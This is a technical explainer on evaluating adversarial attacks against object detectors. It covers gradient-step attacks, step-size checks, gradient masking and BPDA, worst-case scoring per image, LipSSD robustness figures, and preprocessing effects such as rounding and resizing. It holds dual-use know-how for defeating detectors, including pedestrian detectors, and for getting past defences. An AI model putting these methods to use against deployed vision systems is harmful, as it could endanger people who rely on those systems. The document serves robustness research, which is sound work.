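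Next, the attacker recomputes the objective on the altered image and compares the change with the linear prediction, ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. There are three common outcomes:

- The objective moves by about the predicted amount, but the detections stay the same. The step worked and the objective is probably wrong. In the four-pixel example, the sum of box position and score fell by exactly the predicted 2 while the score stayed at 0.90.
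- The objective moves much less than predicted, or the wrong way, but a step a hundredth of the size agrees with the prediction. The function curves too much within ε for one step.
- The prediction fails even for the tiny step. The likely cause is an error in the code, such as a wrong sign or a switch between training and inference mode.

### Noise, larger budgets and random starts

Random sign noise adds +ε or −ε to each pixel value at random. Apart from clipping, it has the same maximum change per pixel value and the same L2 norm as the FGSM perturbation, so it shows how much damage comes from the size of the change alone. Suppose a detector's mAP is 60 on clean images and 50 after FGSM. If noise lowers it to 59, nearly all of FGSM's damage comes from the gradient's direction. If noise lowers it to 51, almost none does. If noise lowers it to 45, FGSM is weaker than random noise, which suggests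 a wrong sign or a misdirected objective. A few noise draws per image are enough.

Random noise can also serve as an attack if the attacker tries many draws and keeps the one that most degrades the detector's output. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 draws per image, and Athalye and colleagues recommend 100,000 or more. Even 10,000 draws per image require a million passes through the detector for 100 images. If this search succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack is faulty.

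Raising ε should make an attack stronger, because every image within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. With ε = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn any photograph into uniform grey, where no detector can find a pedestrian except by chance. If a detector still works after PGD at that budget, the problem is in the attack. FGSM's damage doesn't have to rise steadily with ε, since a longer step can overshoot, as in the one-pixel example. But if damage falls as ε rises, the result at the larger ε understates what an attacker could do. The five-step attack of Cilloni and colleagues fails this check because it left RetinaNet with a higher mAP at ε = 0.1 than at 0.02.

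With a random start, the attacker moves the image to a random point within ε before computing the gradient. If the attack now succeeds, the gradient at the clean image was unrepresentative. It may have been zero there, or adversarial training may have distorted it. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten starting points. Each start needs only one backward pass, so this takes less compute than a long PGD run, although many pixels end up changed by less than ε.

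### More steps on the same objective

Running PGD on the same objective as FGSM tests only the effect of using a single step. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM. If it does less, it has probably become stuck at a local optimum, which Athalye and colleagues treat as a warning sign of gradient masking.

PGD can also be weak, and its step size matters as much as the number of steps. Li and colleagues tried step sizes of ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε on detectors and found that ε/4 gave the strongest attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps; if the attack improves, the shorter run had not converged. They report that attacks on classifiers with ε = 8 and steps of 1 on the 0–255 scale generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, so the ten steps common in detector papers may be too few. For example, most of EMS-YOLO's boxes survived ten steps of PGD but not 100.

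APGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, chooses the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the objective, or if the best value has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

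Some PGD programs also miss successful attacks because they return the last image even if only an earlier one fooled the model. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found this flaw in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. For a vanishing attack on a detector, the program should instead return the image with the fewest correct detections.

### Several objectives, image by image

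No number of steps can repair a bad objective, so the attacker also has to try others. Croce and Hein showed how much this matters for classifiers. They ran four attacks on about 50 defended models. Two were versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss based on this ratio of logits:

−(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃)

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits of a correctly classified image. With logits of 10, 6 and 2, the ratio is −0.5, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it. The same scaling would saturate the score under cross-entropy and reduce the gradient to zero. FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients.

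The table gives the percentage accuracy of defended classifiers from four research groups. The budget is about 8 on the 0–255 scale. The ratio column uses a version that aims at nine wrong labels in turn.

| Defence | Clean | Cross-entropy | Logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | Worst per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
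| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Pang and colleagues' model has no robustness, although it looks the most robust of the four when judged by cross-entropy alone. Mądry and colleagues' model gives similar results under all three gradient attacks. Xiao and colleagues' model resists FAB completely but loses most of its accuracy to an attack that doesn't use gradients, as one would expect if its gradients are misleading.

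The last column counts a classifier as correct on an image only if it withstands all four attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend this measure, which they write as

mean over images x of [min over attacks a of f(a(x))]

where f is 1 if the model is right on the attacked image and 0 if it is wrong. The worst result per image can be much lower than the worst average. Suppose four photographs show five pedestrians each, and a detector finds all 20 before the attack:

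| Objective | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of confidences | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| Highest confidence | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Worse of the two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10% |

An attacker with the weights can try both objectives on each photograph and keep the better one, so 10% is the relevant figure.

The worst case is harder to define for mAP because the evaluator ranks detections from all images together. One solution is to choose the attacked version of each image by a per-image measure, such as the fewest objects found at a fixed threshold, and then compute mAP on the chosen images. Choosing by fewest objects found gives the lowest recall at that threshold among the attacks tried, but not necessarily the lowest possible mAP.

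Classifier losses don't always work on detectors. The logit ratio works for an SSD, whose classes compete through a softmax, but a pedestrian detector with one sigmoid score per candidate has no second or third logit, which the ratio needs. Li and colleagues chose not to run Croce and Hein's full AutoAttack ensemble because it is slow on detectors and parts of it apply only to classification.

### Working out the cause

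Suppose one step on the first objective has failed. Two further experiments then narrow down the reason:

| PGD on the same objective | One step on another objective | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The single step was too crude |
| Fails | Succeeds | The first objective was at fault |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The first objective works, but too slowly for one step |
| Fails | Fails | Still open: both may be at fault, or the detector may be robust |

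Choi and Tian's attacks on YOLOv4 show two of these patterns. On KITTI, extra steps added almost nothing to their localization attack, while a single step on objectness did far more damage, so the localization attack was weak because of its loss. Ten steps on objectness did about twice as much damage as one, so a single step was too crude for that loss.

PGD can also succeed because part of the objective, such as a box loss based on pseudo-labels, becomes active only at the second step. A single step from a random start can reveal this because it activates that part without adding steps.

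When all these attacks fail, it makes sense to try PGD on the other objectives and then attacks that don't use the detector's gradients. An attacker can compute the perturbation on a similar undefended detector, or use random search to lower the number of correct detections directly. Either should do less damage than a good gradient attack, so if one does more, the gradients are misleading.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven of them relied on such gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They distinguish three causes, all of which have counterparts in detectors:

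- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical errors. Thresholds and NMS have this effect on an objective built from the final detections.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, like those of Faster R-CNN's training loss. For randomized classifiers, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, for instance when a defence runs an optimization loop on each image before passing it to the network.

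For non-differentiable steps, Athalye and colleagues use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real operation in the forward pass and substitutes a similar differentiable function in the backward pass. If a defence cleans up the image before detection, the cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step changed nothing. The approximation makes each attack step less accurate, so the attack usually needs more steps, and BPDA therefore suits PGD better than FGSM.

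According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), attacks designed around region proposals, anchors or objectness are much less effective on transformer detectors because these detectors lack those parts. A small drop in mAP under such an attack may therefore reflect an objective poorly suited to the detector rather than robustness. The paper's own attack targets the encoder's attention mechanism instead.

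### LipSSD under six attacks

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, tested a defence that doesn't involve adversarial images. They limit how strongly a detector can react to any small change. A network f is L-Lipschitz if every perturbation δ satisfies

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the L2 norm. LipSSD is an SSD whose convolutional layers, except in the part that predicts the boxes, have L = 1. A variant, SLipSSD, rescales the layers' outputs, which improves clean accuracy but weakens the limit. The researchers also trained an ordinary SSD and an SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's method.

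They attacked the models with 40 steps of PGD on the classification loss and on the localization loss, 100 iterations of DAG, and 50 iterations of each version of TOG. These are the mAP figures on PASCAL VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | L2 budget | Clean | Classification | Localization | DAG | TOG fabrication | TOG vanishing | TOG mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 3 | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
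| SLipSSD | 3 | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 7.0 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 40.0 |
| LipSSD | 3 | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 41.4 | 37.4 | 52.0 |
| SSD, adversarially trained | 5 | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD, adversarially trained | 5 | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

LipSSD beats the standard SSD under every attack, which is good evidence that it is more robust. Its robustness depends on the attack's objective, as it keeps 92% of its clean mAP under the mislabelling attack but only 29% under the classification attack. Its resistance doesn't seem to come from saturated scores, because DAG, which works on logits, does less damage than the attack on the classification loss.

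The ranking of the two adversarially trained models depends on the attack. SLipSSD is ahead under four attacks, by up to 15.3 points, and the ordinary SSD is ahead under the two attacks that both models trained on. When each model is judged by its single most damaging attack, the ordinary SSD is slightly better, with 15.1 compared with 13.2. Lébé and colleagues don't report the worst result for each image, which could be lower for both models and might reverse the order again.

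The attack budget can also change how detectors rank. On KITTI, under the vanishing attack with a budget of 1, SLipSSD scored 76.3 and LipSSD scored 75.9. With a budget of 3, SLipSSD scored 43.2 and LipSSD scored 64.9. SLipSSD had a higher clean mAP, and a budget of 1 was too small to reveal the difference in robustness.

These budgets are not comparable with an FGSM ε. An SSD image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values, so an L2 norm of 3 corresponds to a typical change of 3/√270,000, or about 1.5 on the 0–255 scale. FGSM with ε = 8 has an L2 norm of about 16. A one-step attack under an L2 budget also has a different formula, because the best step under the linear approximation is proportional to the gradient g:

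x′ = x + ε · g/‖g‖₂

Lébé and colleagues report no single-step attack and no random-noise baseline. They chose the number of iterations so that each attack would use its whole budget, but an attack that has done so can still improve by changing direction. Doubling the iterations would have tested whether the attacks were still improving.

### Changes between the attack and the test

Attack programs compute pixel values as decimals, but common image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, found that converting the decimals to whole numbers noticeably weakens attacks on classifiers. To counter this, they round each value up or down according to the gradient instead of to the nearest whole number.

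The effect of converting pixel values to whole numbers depends on the attack. With ε = 8/255, FGSM changes a pixel value of 100 to 108 or 92, and rounding alters neither. With ε = 0.03, the change is 7.65, which gives 107.65 or 92.35. Rounding these to 108 and 92 slightly exceeds the budget. Cutting off the decimals gives 107 and 92, so upward changes shrink and downward changes grow. Rounding can weaken an attack more if it makes many small changes. A perturbation with a typical change of 1.5, like those in the LipSSD tests, probably includes many changes below 0.5, which rounding erases if the original pixel values are whole numbers.

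Resizing can weaken an attack more. If a program halves an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, two changes of +8 and two of −8 in the same block cancel out. If the signs were random, the typical change would fall from 8 to 4. When Winter and colleagues tested AFOG on DETR, returning the attacked images to their original size undid most of the damage. An attacker can avoid this problem by including the resizing in the gradient computation, so that the perturbation is computed for the original photograph.

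Padding causes a subtler mismatch. Some programs add grey bars to make an image square, so a 640-by-480-pixel photograph becomes 640 by 640, and a quarter of the result is padding. An attack on the padded image also changes the bars, but cropping the result back to the photograph removes those changes. Setting the perturbation to zero in the bars gives a fairer test.

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can remove part of the perturbation. The attacker can approximate the gradient through the compression with BPDA. To measure how much saving and loading weaken the attack, the evaluator can test each attacked image twice, once directly from memory and once after saving it and loading it as the detector normally would. The clean images should go through the same process, since compression alone can lower mAP. The first result applies to an attacker inside the server, as in Al Islam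 and El-Wakeel's scenario, who can alter the numbers in memory, and the second applies to someone who can only upload photographs.

### Fair comparisons and repeatable results

Suppose an evaluator attacks YOLOv3 by lowering its objectness scores and RT-DETR by lowering the sum of its output tensor, and RT-DETR keeps the higher mAP. RT-DETR may be more robust, or the attack on it may have used a worse objective. Carlini and colleagues warn against comparing defences that faced different attacks. Using the same formula for both detectors doesn't solve the problem, because a sum of confidences covers thousands of background candidates in a YOLO model and a few hundred predictions in a transformer detector, so it can be a good objective for one and a poor one for the other.

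A fairer comparison gives the attacker the same goal, perturbation budget, knowledge and computing time for each detector, tries several objectives suited to each, and takes the detector's worst result on each image. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) blame unreliable robustness tests on flaws that include mismatched models, unverified attack code and uneven computing time. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient attacks under identical conditions.

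The scoring rules need the same care. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which compares detectors with vision-language models under patch attacks, uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 for all models. The confidence threshold is 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for those that accept any class name. Vision-language models have no confidence threshold, and a malformed answer counts as a failure to detect. A model that often gives malformed answers would look vulnerable even without an attack, so its result on clean images is essential.

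For someone else to repeat a one-step attack on a detector, a report has to give:

- the detector's exact weights, its library version, and the mode of the network and its normalization layers;
- the objective as a formula, including the tensor it uses, the selection of candidates, the weights of its terms, and whether the step raises or lowers it;
- the source of the labels, and the confidence threshold if they are pseudo-labels;
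- ε with its norm and pixel scale, and the image size at which it applies;
- any random starts and seeds, and for PGD the step size, the number of steps and the rule for choosing the final image;
- the resizing, padding, rounding and file format between attack and test;
- the test images, the metric, and the thresholds for confidence, IoU and NMS;
- the results for clean images and random sign noise under the same conditions.

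Carlini and colleagues also ask for the code and the trained model, because a paper rarely has room for every detail. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they studied as attacking them.
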